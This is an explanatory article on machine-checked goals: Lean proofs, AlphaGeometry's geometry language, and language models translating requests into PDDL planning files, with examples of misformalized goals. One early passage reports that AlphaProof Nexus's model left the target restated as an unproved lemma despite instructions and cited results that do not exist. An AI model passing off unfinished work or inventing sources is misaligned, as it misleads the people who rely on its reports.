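# Machine-checked goals: AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, language-model planners and the translation of goals into formal language

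## What it means to give a machine a formally stated goal

A formal statement is a claim or goal written in a language with exact rules, so that a computer program can decide whether a result meets it. Mathematicians and engineers have used such statements for decades to check proofs and software and to set tasks for planning programs. More recently, AI developers have combined them with machine learning. A trained model, usually a large language model, searches for a proof or plan, and a separate, conventional program checks what it finds. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, for example, prove competition problems in mathematics this way. Other systems use a language model to turn a person's request into a task for a planning program.

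The checking is very reliable, but people rarely begin with a formal statement. They begin with something they want and put it into words, which they or a machine then translate into the formal language. The checker is given only the translation, so it can't detect a mismatch between the translation and what the person wanted. These systems therefore raise the question of whether translation is now where goals go wrong.

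### A proposer, a statement and a checker

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system with a typical design. A mathematician supplies a file in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The file contains the theorem to prove, with Lean's placeholder "sorry" where the proof should go, and markers show which parts the system may edit. A language model drafts a proof, Lean compiles it, and any error messages go back to the model for another attempt. A validator then confirms that the final proof compiles and that the theorem still makes the same claim. When the system solved an open problem, experts on the team read the Lean statement to see whether it captured the original conjecture, because the software did not check this.

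The proposer in this design can be unreliable. On problems that AlphaProof Nexus failed to solve, the model often restated the target as a helper lemma and left that lemma unproved, even when instructed not to. In other drafts it relied on supposedly published results that did not exist. A hurried human reader might have accepted some of these drafts, but none counted as a proof because each still contained a "sorry".

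Most language models instead get their goals through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge sample answers, a separate reward model learns to predict those judgments, and training pushes the main model toward answers that score well. Some developers add written principles, but these also act through the training signal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the reward model as a stand-in for preferences that are vague, shift with context and leave edge cases unsettled. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that training uses. People have to infer the finished model's goals from its behavior.

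People can read, debate and correct a Lean theorem before the search for a proof begins, which is much of the appeal of formal goals for safety researchers. *Formal Raising* (2026) adds that training can make an unwanted behavior very unlikely but not impossible, whereas a formal invariant rules it out, at least within the modeled system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) built a research program on this idea, combining a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise separates specifying what a system should do from building and verifying it.

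A formally stated goal also has a practical benefit, because a checker can verify each output and nobody has to verify the neural network that produced it. Verifying a network directly is hard. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2017 result that verifying even simple properties of one common kind of network is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast on every large case.

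The same paper also argues that reward models, preference data and written principles only shift the alignment problem to the specification. This objection also applies to a formal goal, but the specification is then explicit and usually short, which is a large gain when the goal is to prove a theorem. It is hard to see what a formal statement of "be a good assistant" would be. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (2026) also warns that designers who have the right goal may still encode it too narrowly or incompletely.

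### Lean and PDDL

Lean is a proof assistant, software in which definitions, theorems and proofs are written as code that a machine can check. Leonardo de Moura released it in 2013, and according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), mathematicians have adopted it more widely than any other proof assistant. The user states a theorem and then builds a proof from steps called tactics, while Lean tracks what remains to be proved.

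A small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects the finished proof. Tactics and the AI that chooses them can be complicated, but they must ultimately produce a proof in the kernel's own minimal language. *What is the kernel?* explains that a bug in the search therefore cannot make an invalid proof valid, so a reader needs to trust only the kernel. The kernel is also small enough that outside programmers can write their own versions and compare results.

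Most people who state a theorem in Lean take their terms from Mathlib, its large shared library. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors. Using the library saves a lot of work, but it makes a formal statement depend on definitions its author may never have read. If the library defines a term differently from how the author understands it, the statement won't mean what the author intended. Rothgang reminds mathematicians that even if a paper's proofs were certified, someone would still need to review its definitions.

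The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from the late 1990s, is a formal language for describing planning tasks. A PDDL task lists the possible actions, with the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes, along with the starting situation and the goal. In the basic language, the goal is a condition on the final situation. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the start to the goal. To check a plan, a program steps through it, confirms that each action is possible at that point, and tests whether the final situation meets the goal. In some recent systems, a language model writes the goal and a conventional planner does all the searching.

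Checking a plan, unlike checking a proof in pure mathematics, relies on a model of the world. If the PDDL file leaves out the fact that a dropped glass breaks, the checker will pass a plan that drops the glass. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines a guarantee as holding only with respect to the model of the world.

### From intention to checked result

A person's intention is expressed in words, the words are translated into a formal statement, and a result is checked against that statement. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) trace much the same chain through the sets of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers. They call the kernel the "trust boundary". It certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but the earlier steps need some other kind of check.

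The informal statement of a problem can fail to convey the intended goal even before anyone translates it into formal language. AlphaProof Nexus, working on a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open questions, solved a version about real-valued functions. Green then explained to the team that he had intended complex-valued ones. In other cases, the statement is wrong. One test problem that Ammanamanchi and colleagues found asks for the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. It gives them as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. But the equation rearranges to u² − 3x² = 1, so the correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The problem's author had swapped x and u, and a perfect translation into Lean would preserve the error.

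The next step is to translate the words into a formal statement, which researchers call autoformalization when a machine does it. A formal statement is faithful if it means what its author intended; otherwise it is a misformalization. Machine translators still produce enough misformalizations that researchers measure how often they occur and sort them into types.

The checker handles only the last step, from formal statement to checked result, and even here the software has had bugs. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean could let a file compile normally even though its theorem never reached the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three supposed proofs from one AI prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, that depended on this bug. Lean's developers fixed it, and a stricter tool called Comparator now exists for proofs from untrusted sources, a category that in Lean's manual includes unreviewed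 AI-generated proofs. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator then confirms that the submitted proof is for exactly that theorem, with the same definitions, that the kernels accept it, and that it uses only permitted axioms.

Checking a proof with Comparator is about as strict as checking gets, but it doesn't cover the earlier steps. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a Comparator user must still trust, among other things, that the theorem statement contains no human error.

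### Too weak and too strong

A formal goal can be weaker or stronger than what the person intended. Suppose someone wants a household robot to put all the mugs on a shelf, and any shelf will do. The goal "no mug is on the table" is too weak. It admits all the intended end states but also those with mugs on the floor, so a plan can meet it without doing what the person wanted. The goal "every mug is on the top shelf" is too strong because it admits only some of the intended end states. If the top shelf is too small, no plan can meet it, even if the mugs would fit on other shelves.

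Let A be the set of end states that the formal goal allows and I the set that the person intended. The goal is faithful if A = I, too weak if A contains all of I and other states as well, and too strong if A is only a part of I. The two sets can also overlap without either containing the other. Suppose the person wants every mug on a shelf, but the formal goal is "The red mug is on the top shelf." This goal allows states in which the other mugs are still on the table, and it excludes states in which every mug is on a lower shelf.

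Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, make the same comparison for computer programs, where the sets consist of pairs of input and output. One of their tasks asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. They had a language model translate this into logic 30 times. The correct specification came up 5 times, and a wrong one that allowed the answer −1 for every list came up 8 times. The wrong one is too weak, because a faulty program that returns −1 for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 would pass the check, although the right answer is 1 (counting positions from zero). Another formula in their paper is too strong, because it requires a drop and so rejects the correct answer −1 for a list that only rises. Dai and colleagues also point out that software cannot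 simply compute A and I and compare them, because only the user knows I.

A theorem has no end states, so the comparison goes by implication. If the intended theorem implies the formal one but the formal one does not imply it back, the formal statement is too weak, and a proof of it leaves part of the work undone. One Lean version of a 1983 Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and drops the second half of the question, which was to determine when the two sides are equal. If the formal theorem implies the intended one and not the other way round, it is too strong. A proof would more than suffice, but there may be no proof to find. (Implication has to mean a reasonably direct argument here. In strict logic any two true theorems imply each other, and a false one implies everything.)

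Leaving out a condition makes a theorem logically stronger, because a theorem with fewer conditions claims more. Ammanamanchi and colleagues instead class missing conditions with omissions that leave a statement "weaker" than the original. Their example is a textbook exercise about finite-dimensional vector spaces whose Lean version omits "finite-dimensional" and so makes its claim about all vector spaces. They treat the condition as essential, but the general claim is also true, since every subspace of a vector space has a complement (given the axiom of choice). This omission therefore did no harm, but many others turn a true theorem into a false one.

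### Subtraction that stops at zero

Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Subtracting one natural number from another must return a natural number, so Lean returns 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* gives 8 − 20 = 0 as an example. Weng (2023), a newcomer, asked on the Lean community's chat forum why Lean accepted 0 − 1 = 0. Another user replied that the alternative would be to make people prove before every subtraction that the result is not negative, which would be tedious. The convention is reasonable, but it can mislead people who expect ordinary subtraction.

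The statement "for every natural number n, n − 1 + 1 = n" is false in Lean, although it looks like elementary algebra. At n = 0, Lean computes 0 − 1 = 0 and then 0 + 1 = 1, so the statement becomes 1 = 0. Whoever wrote it presumably meant only n of at least 1, where n − 1 makes sense. Including 0 makes the statement too strong, so no prover can prove it. Requiring n to be at least 1 fixes it, as does declaring n an integer.

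Suppose a shop has a items in stock and has promised b of them to customers. Someone wants a proof that the stock covers the promises, and writes the goal as "a − b is at least 0". On paper this is the same as saying that a is at least b, but in Lean's natural numbers it holds whatever a and b are. With 3 items in stock and 5 promised, 3 − 5 is 0, which is at least 0. The kernel will correctly accept a one-line proof, but the goal is too weak for that proof to show that the stock covers the promises. The author should have written "b ≤ a" or used integers. An older manual page, Lean's *Natural numbers*, shows that 5 − 10 comes out as −5 in the integers.

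Errors like these occur in real test sets. One problem concerns the set M of numbers a² + 1 and the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The correct answer is that M is a proper subset of N, because M contains 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, and N contains all of these and also 1. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so b² − 4b becomes zero instead of negative when b is 1, 2 or 3. N then loses 1 and 2 and begins at 5, which makes it a proper subset of M. The formal statement is therefore false, and "too strong" hardly describes the error, since the statement is about a different set.

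Failing to exclude zero can also make a theorem's condition impossible to satisfy. Another problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms whose positions divide n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides the nth term. The Lean version did not exclude n = 0. Mathlib gives zero an empty list of divisors, so at n = 0 the condition requires an empty sum, which is 0, to equal 2⁰, which is 1. No sequence satisfies this condition, so the theorem is vacuously true and trivial to prove. The missing exclusion makes this statement too weak, whereas it made "n − 1 + 1 = n" too strong.

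In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the subtraction mistakes truncation errors and note that they are easy to overlook because the code compiles. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran an automatic checker over 13 versions of five test sets, about 10,000 problems, many of them duplicates, it flagged 796 cases of natural-number subtraction that might stop at zero. Many of these warnings may be harmless.

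A goal that is too strong is often noticed because the search keeps failing or somebody finds a counterexample. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two AI provers on 20 flawed problems that were impossible to prove as stated, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. A goal that is too weak produces no such signs, because the search succeeds and the checker approves the result. When the same researchers tested provers on a set in which human editors had repaired weakened statements, the success rates fell.

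## AlphaGeometry: goals in a small geometry language

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry proves theorems of plane geometry. Its formal language is much smaller than Lean's, with only nine relations in the first version. If a smaller language left fewer ways to misstate a goal, translation would be safest here.

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, built the first version of AlphaGeometry for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a mathematics contest for high-school students. Stating most IMO geometry problems in Lean would have required a lot of groundwork, so they instead adapted a language from older geometry programs and left out problems that did not fit, such as inequalities.

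### Nine relations and a question mark

Lowercase letters stand for points, and each relation takes a fixed number of them.

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| cong a b c d | AB and CD have the same length |
| perp a b c d | AB is perpendicular to CD |
| para a b c d | AB is parallel to CD |
| coll a b c | A, B and C lie on one line |
| cyclic a b c d | A, B, C and D lie on one circle |
| eqangle a b c d e f g h | the angle from AB to CD equals the angle from EF to GH |
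| eqratio a b c d e f g h | the ratio of AB to CD equals the ratio of EF to GH |
| aconst a b c d x | the angle between AB and CD is x |
| rconst a b c d y | AB/CD = y |

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, describe the second version and give a short example of a translation. The problem in English is to take a triangle ABC with AB = AC and prove that angles B and C are equal. In the formal language, the givens come first:

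`triangle a b c; a b = a c`

The goal follows on the same line:

`? eqangle b a b c c b c a`

The words "triangle a b c" introduce three points that form a triangle, and the semicolon ends the clause. The condition "a b = a c" means that AB and AC have the same length, which "cong a b a c" would also express. The question mark separates the givens from the goal. The eight letters after "eqangle" name, in pairs, the lines BA, BC, CB and CA, so the goal is to prove that the angle from BA to BC, at corner B, equals the angle from CB to CA, at corner C.

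The order of the pairs matters because these angles have a direction. If B is on the left, C is on the right and A is above them, with base angles of 70°, then the turn from BA to BC is 70° clockwise, and so is the turn from CB to CA. A translator who wrote the last two pairs as "c a c b" would get a counterclockwise turn of 70° at C, and the goal would be false. The swap is easy to miss because angle BCA and angle ACB are the same in everyday geometry.

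### How the system finds a proof

AlphaGeometry first runs a symbolic engine, a conventional program that derives every fact it can from the givens. One part applies geometric rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one." The other does algebra. It assigns each line a number for its direction, so that an equality between two angles becomes a linear equation, and then solves all the equations together. For instance, from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, it works out that b = d. The two parts take turns until they derive the goal or neither can add anything new.

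Many proofs need a point that isn't in the problem statement, and the engine can't add one itself. When it gets stuck, a language model proposes a new point and the engine tries again. In the isosceles problem, the model proposes D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and their angles at B and C are equal. Harder problems can take up to 16 rounds, and the system can explore up to 512 different sequences of constructions at once. A useless point slows the search but doesn't change the goal.

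Trinh and colleagues trained this model on 100 million theorems that they generated by sampling random figures and using the engine to derive facts about them. The training used no human proofs. On 30 IMO problems that people had translated, the engine solved 14 alone and 25 with the language model.

### What the second version added

The first language could not express questions such as "find the angle," equations containing sums of angles or lengths, or how one point moves as another does. It also allowed at most two conditions on each new point. AlphaGeometry2 removed all these limits. For example, it uses an asterisk as a placeholder for something fixed, so a goal can state that a moving point stays on some fixed circle without naming the circle.

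Chervonyi and colleagues count 45 geometry problems in the IMOs of 2000 to 2024, which they write as 50 formal problems because some had to be split. AlphaGeometry's language covers 66% of the 50, and AlphaGeometry2's covers 88%. The number solved rose from 27 (54%) to 42 (84%). Of the eight that AlphaGeometry2 did not solve, six cannot be stated in its language, and the search failed on the other two.

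The remaining 12% involve solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations, or figures with an arbitrary number of points. Chervonyi and colleagues wrote several pages of rules for inequalities and for the order of points on a line, but did not add them to the system. They call that extension a substantial undertaking.

The 88% also measures coverage of IMO problems only, a narrow selection of geometry. In their mostly friendly critique, *AlphaGeometry2*, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus point out that many basic geometric concepts never appear in IMO problems. The language therefore cannot express some simple problems that a good high-school student would solve.

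Problem 4 of IMO 2024 is an example of what the larger language can express. In triangle ABC, I is the incenter, the center of the circle that touches all three sides. X and Y are points on BC such that the line through X parallel to AC and the line through Y parallel to AB both touch that circle. The line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. Contestants had to prove that angles KIL and YPX add up to 180°.

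Chervonyi and colleagues list this among the problems with linear equations that the first language could not capture. The new relation "angeq" takes several lines, multiplies the direction of each by a chosen number, and requires the total plus a constant to be zero. If d stands for a line's direction, the goal is equivalent to

d(IL) − d(IK) + d(PX) − d(PY) = 180°.

A line has the same direction whichever way one travels along it, so directions that differ by 180° count as equal and the right-hand side can be replaced by 0°. The equation then rearranges to d(IL) − d(IK) = d(PY) − d(PX), an equality of two directed angles that the old "eqangle" can express. But a translator has to notice this rearrangement, and anyone who checks the translation has to work back through it. With "angeq" the formal goal stays closer to the words of the problem.

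At the contest, people translated the problem by hand. AlphaGeometry2 then solved it within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The system added a point E on the line BI so that AEB is a right angle, which produced the similar triangles the proof needed. Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, gave the solution all seven points. DeepMind's other system, AlphaProof, solved three of the remaining five problems.

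### Translating from English

Chervonyi and colleagues also tried to automate the translation. They translated several dozen geometry problems by hand and put them into a prompt for Gemini, Google's language model. Gemini translated each new problem five times, then merged the attempts into one answer in a sixth call. This produced formal versions of 33 of the 44 IMO problems that the language can express. They report that Gemini made almost no mistakes on easier problems. They do not explain how they judged a translation to be correct or what went wrong with the other 11.

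Translation failures limit how many problems the system can solve from English. Davis and Marcus calculated that it could solve at most 60% of the IMO problems, using an earlier figure of 30 successful translations. With 33, the limit is 66%, still well below the 84% that AlphaGeometry2 reached on hand-written formal statements. They object to the phrase "gold-medalist performance" partly because human contestants have to understand the English themselves. A year later, at IMO 2025, the system was given Problem 2 in English and solved it in 20 seconds, although one problem is little evidence of how often translation would fail.

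Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *NL2AGBench*, using ten language models and 48 problems. Given a description of the language but no examples, the best model, GPT-5.4, produced usable statements for 75% of the problems. When the models also received 54 worked examples, Gemini 3.1 reached 83.3%. The gains came largely from better grammar. Qwen3, the best of the open models, rose from 12.5% to 45.8%, while three small open models never produced a usable statement.

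Some of the wrong translations were grammatical. In one, the model wrote "r_triangle a b c", which makes a triangle with a right angle at A, and then set the goal "perp a b b c", which requires a right angle at B. No triangle has two right angles, but AlphaGeometry accepted the statement and searched for a proof without finding one.

Xiao and colleagues found such errors by watching for runs that froze, and they stopped any run that produced nothing new for five minutes. They counted a translation as successful if AlphaGeometry ran it without trouble, so a translation that states a different theorem passes as long as the system can prove it. The 83.3% is therefore the share of translations that were usable, and the share that state the original theorem could be lower.

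### What a diagram can catch

AlphaGeometry also works with a numerical diagram, a set of coordinates for the points that satisfies the conditions of the problem. In the first version, each point had at most two conditions, so a program could easily make the diagram by placing the points one after another where two lines or circles cross. AlphaGeometry2 also accepts problems such as a triangle with incenter I in which IA is twice IB. The triangle already determines I, so the extra condition constrains the whole triangle, and there is no general recipe for drawing it.

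The program therefore begins with a rough placement, measures how badly it violates the conditions, and moves the points to reduce the error. If that fails, it starts again from another placement. Using this method, Chervonyi and colleagues found diagrams for 43 of 44 IMO problems within an hour.

They include the goal among the conditions that the diagram must satisfy. A failed search therefore suggests that the givens contradict each other or that the goal can't hold alongside them. The search should fail for the triangle with two right angles and for the isosceles problem with its last two pairs swapped. The swapped goal could hold only if the base angles were 0° or 90°, and neither gives a real triangle. A failed search doesn't prove that the problem is faulty, because the search also failed on one genuine IMO problem.

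Many faulty statements can still be drawn. Suppose the translator forgets "a b = a c" in the isosceles problem. The statement then claims that angles B and C are equal in every triangle, which is false. But the program makes the diagram satisfy the goal, so it will draw an isosceles triangle and succeed. The proof search will fail later, possibly without anyone working out why.

The translator could also make the opposite mistake and repeat the given as the goal, writing "triangle a b c; a b = a c ? cong a b a c". This statement has a diagram and an immediate proof, but the proof shows nothing about the angles. The first statement is too strong and the second is too weak, and the diagram doesn't reveal either error.

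AlphaGeometry2 also takes some facts from the diagram, such as that two points are distinct or that two triangles have the same orientation (clockwise or counterclockwise), and lists them as steps in the proof. A proof that uses such a fact covers only figures in which the fact holds, so the check is less strict than Lean's, where everything must follow from the written statement. *Euclean* (2026), a paper on translating geometry into Lean, describes the specialized geometry languages as having "limited formal guarantees."

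### Later geometry systems

*AI for Mathematics*, a review by Ju and Dong (2026), describes HAGeo, which replaces the language model with fixed rules for adding points. HAGeo tries midpoints, reflections and the intersections of lines and circles, and it also performs at gold-medal level. This suggests that proposing points no longer requires a trained model. Somebody still has to supply the formal statements, though. Xiao and colleagues trained on HAGeo-409, a problem set that pairs each problem with an AlphaGeometry version that people had checked.

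Others have translated geometry problems into Lean, where the translator has to spell out what a reader would take from the picture, such as the order of points on a line or that two points are different. *Euclean* first has a model state these assumptions explicitly and then translates them into Mathlib's terms. Human judges found 48.89% of its first translations correct. For 73.33% of the problems, at least one of five translations was correct.

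Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MechGeo*, put a small language in front of Lean. A language model writes the problem in GeoIR, a compact geometry language, and a conventional program converts the result into Lean by fixed rules. Across seven language models and 200 problems, 96.7% of the resulting statements compiled. When the same models wrote Lean directly, 36.6% did. (The GeoIR method allowed up to five calls to a model and the direct method only one attempt, which accounts for some of the gap.)

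A second language model then grades each statement as consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent with the English problem. The grade makes up 70% of a score, and the other 30% is the share of the statement's points that the English text mentions. The pass mark is 0.6, so a statement graded "consistent" always passes, and one graded "partially consistent" passes if the text mentions at least five-sixths of its points.

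This pipeline produced Lean statements for 43 past IMO problems. MechGeo's prover proved 29 of them and refuted the other 14 with counterexamples that Lean checked. The original problems are true theorems, so those 14 translations had to be wrong, even though they had compiled and gone through the grading. After experts repaired them, the prover proved all 14. Attempting refutation was therefore a good way to detect false statements, but it couldn't show that the 29 proved statements were faithful to the original problems. Shen and colleagues relied on a human audit for that.

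### Does a small language prevent mistakes?

A small language rules out some mistakes by limiting what people can express. AlphaGeometry's language has no subtraction that stops at zero and no large library of definitions to misread. Trinh and colleagues also designed the first version to build up a figure one object at a time, which made contradictory givens hard to write. A Lean statement, by contrast, can easily contain conditions that nothing satisfies. AlphaGeometry2 allows more conditions on a point, which weakens this protection, but the diagram search makes up for some of the loss. GeoIR has a similar benefit because its fixed rules mean the model doesn't need to know Mathlib.

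But the swapped pair, the forgotten condition and the right angle at the wrong corner all occur in statements that use only relations the language allows. MechGeo's 14 false statements are a larger sample of the same problem. GeoIR made it much easier for models to write statements that compile, but about a third of the IMO statements were still false.

A small language also causes some errors of its own, because a translator has to drop any part of the goal that the language can't express. Shen and colleagues note that "D lies on BC" can mean that D is anywhere on the infinite line, on the segment including its endpoints, or strictly between B and C. A translator can write any of the three in Lean and may pick the wrong one, but AlphaGeometry's "coll" can express only the first.

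In two of the worked examples that Xiao and colleagues gave to their models, the formal version omits such conditions. In one problem, PB is shorter than PC, B lies on the segment PX and C lies on the segment PY. The formal version, which people had verified, puts X on the line PB and Y on the line PC and omits the rest. The other problem has a triangle with AB shorter than AC, and its formal version allows any triangle. Such omissions are often harmless, since a statement about directed angles can cover several arrangements of the points. But the formal theorem is then more general than the original, and someone has to check that it is still true.

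When a translation drops a condition from the goal, the formal statement becomes too weak. Problem 1 of IMO 2004 asks for a proof that two circles share a point on the side BC of a triangle. The AlphaGeometry version asks only for a proof that this point, P, is collinear with B and C. AlphaGeometry proved this, and its routine for removing unneeded conditions found that the proof never used the given that a point O is the midpoint of BC. Trinh and colleagues correctly present this as the discovery of a more general theorem. They also note that in the general version P need not lie between B and C, as the original problem requires. The unused midpoint may therefore have been a sign that the translation had dropped part of the goal.

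## Planners that take their goal from a language model

The geometry systems work on problems that are already carefully worded. A planner often has to start from a casual request, such as "tidy up" said to a home robot. A conventional planner can't process such a request, and few people can write PDDL, so researchers have used language models to translate requests into PDDL.

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, and later studies often start from it. The system uses PDDL, which divides a task into a domain file containing the action rules and a problem file containing the objects, the starting facts and the goal. An expert writes the domain file once for each type of task. For each new request, OpenAI's GPT-4 writes the problem file, with one worked example in its prompt. A conventional planner called Fast Downward then searches for a plan, and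 GPT-4 translates the plan into English.

### Five blocks

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a tower of five blocks, which from top to bottom are b5, b3, b4, b2 and b1, with b1 on the table. A robot arm moves one block at a time, and each block can have only one other block directly on top of it. The request is to put b1 on b2, b3 on b5, and b4 on b1.

When GPT-4 had to plan by itself, it proposed six moves. The fourth was impossible because it put b2 on b5, where GPT-4 had already put b3.

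When the researchers asked for a PDDL file instead, GPT-4 got the goal right:

`(:goal (and (on b1 b2) (on b3 b5) (on b4 b1)))`

But it made two mistakes in the starting facts. It described the arm with the made-up term "empty" instead of "arm-empty", and it left out the fact that b1 is on the table. Either mistake is enough to prevent a plan. The arm can lift a block only when "arm-empty" holds, so without that fact no first move is possible. And if the file doesn't place b1 on the table, the rule for picking up a block from the table never applies to b1, so b1 can't get onto b2.

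With a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote a correct file. The planner returned 12 actions, which make up six moves because the arm lifts a block and then releases it:

1. b5 to the table
2. b3 onto b5
3. b4 to the table
4. b2 to the table
5. b1 onto b2
6. b4 onto b1

Suppose GPT-4 had left "b4 on b1" out of the goal. The first ten actions would then be enough, because b3 is on b5 and b1 is on b2 after the fifth move. No plan could be shorter, since all five blocks have to move at least once. The plan would pass the check with b4 still on the table. It would be two actions too short, but a user would have no reason to notice.

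An extra condition is usually easier to spot. If GPT-4 had added "b2 on b4", the goal would have required b4 on b1, b1 on b2, and b2 on b4. Blocks can't be stacked in a circle, so the planner would have found no plan.

### A test on seven types of task

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 20 tasks in each of seven domains from past planning competitions. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which each method produced a plan, whether or not it was the shortest. The first column of figures shows the results when GPT-4 wrote the plan itself after seeing an example.

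| Domain | GPT-4 plans alone | GPT-4 writes PDDL, no example | GPT-4 writes PDDL, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Grippers (carrying objects between rooms) | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Tyreworld (changing tires) | 15 | 0 | 90 |
| Storage (moving crates with hoists) | 25 | 0 | 85 |
| Termes (building towers) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
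| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worked example raised the success rate on Blocksworld from 0% to 90%. It showed GPT-4 which terms the action rules use and how completely a problem file has to describe the initial state. Most of the remaining failures also came from faulty problem files. In Floortile, for instance, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles are next to each other, so the robots could not move between them and the planner found no plan.

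All of these failures show up when the planner runs. If a file's goal were missing a condition, the planner would normally still produce a plan, and a test that counts plans would record it as a success.

### When two planning problems mean the same

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, object to this way of scoring, which they say LLM+P and other studies use. A language model can write a valid file that a planner can solve but that has nothing to do with the request. Their benchmark instead compares the model's file with a correct reference file. Because the same task can be written in many ways, their program compares the meaning of the files, not the text, in three steps.

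First, it turns each file into a graph in which each object and each fact is a point, and links connect each fact to its objects. The links record the order of the objects, so "b1 on b2" differs from "b2 on b1".

Second, it completes the goal by adding every fact that is true in all the reachable situations that meet it. In the five-block task, the three goal conditions mean that every block either sits on another block or has one on top of it. The arm can't be holding any of them, so it must be empty. A file that adds "arm-empty" to the goal therefore describes the same task as one that leaves it out. Adding "b2 is on the table" would change the task by making the goal slightly too strong, because the request also allows b2 to stand on b3, in a single tower of five. The 12-action plan happens to meet this stronger goal too.

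Third, the program looks for a way to pair the objects in one file with those in the other so that all the starting facts and completed goal facts match. Paired blocks can have different names, but they must have the same role in both files, at the start and in the goal. If the request is only for "a tower of height 3", any blocks can be used, so the program matches the starting facts and the goals separately.

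Zuo and colleagues prove that this procedure accepts two files exactly when the planning problems are equivalent under their definition. The procedure would reject the five-block file without "b4 on b1". Its second step needs rules written for each domain, and Zuo and colleagues wrote them only for Blocksworld, Gripper and a simplified Floor Tile. The definition also assumes that both files use the same action rules.

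The benchmark has 145,918 pairs of descriptions and PDDL files, which the researchers generated from templates. Some descriptions are explicit and list every fact, so the model mostly has to transcribe them. Others are abstract. In one, the robot has to turn each stack of blocks upside down, so the model has to work out where every block should end up.

Of the files that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote without an example in its prompt, 96.1% parsed and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% were correct. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google that the researchers had trained on the task, scored highest at 34.2%. A similar gap between valid and correct output appears when models translate mathematics into Lean.

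Many of the incorrect files had the right goal, though. The Blocksworld and Gripper domains don't sort objects into types, but the models often added types such as "block" or "ball", as many PDDL files on the internet do. GPT-4 did the same in its first five-block file. Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers ignored the added types. Because an incorrect file can still have the right goal, 24.8% is only a lower limit on how often GPT-4o got the goal right.

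### Newer scores

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying and checking the plans of AI agents. They call specification the bottleneck, citing the Planetarium benchmark, on which 24.8% of GPT-4o's PDDL translations and 34.2% of the trained Gemma model's were correct. Though the review is from 2026, both models date from 2024.

Newer models do far better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 60 Planetarium problems, minus a few that timed out, and allowed each up to two repairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a file equivalent to the reference for 93.2% of the problems, or 98.3% with an example in the prompt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 started at 96.7% and reached 100% after repairs. GPT-4.1-mini reached only 26.7%, or 41.7% with an example.

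These problems were probably easier than Planetarium as a whole. The files in this part of the study, which also drew on a second benchmark, averaged about 18 facts, whereas about 80% of Planetarium's files have more than 40. But GPT-4.1-mini did badly on the same small problems, so most of the improvement must come from the models. For short, precisely worded tasks in these three domains, the best models have nearly closed the gap that Planetarium revealed.

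A good method can also make up for a weak model. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025), a survey of about 80 works, describes a system called TIC that reached almost 100% accuracy on the LLM+P domains with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model than GPT-4. The model translated the request into a simpler intermediate form, and a logical reasoner processed the result. MechGeo's GeoIR divides the work in much the same way for geometry.

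The best models' performance on richer tasks is harder to judge. Rosa and colleagues also tried an extended version of PDDL that includes quantities, durations and something to minimize, such as fuel. GPT-5.5's files passed all the automatic checks 98.3% of the time, but without an example only 6.7% matched the reference file. Planetarium's test of meaning doesn't cover this version, so the researchers compared the files fact by fact, allowing only for different object names. A file can fail that comparison and still describe the right task, so the true share of correct files could be anywhere between the two figures, or a little outside them.

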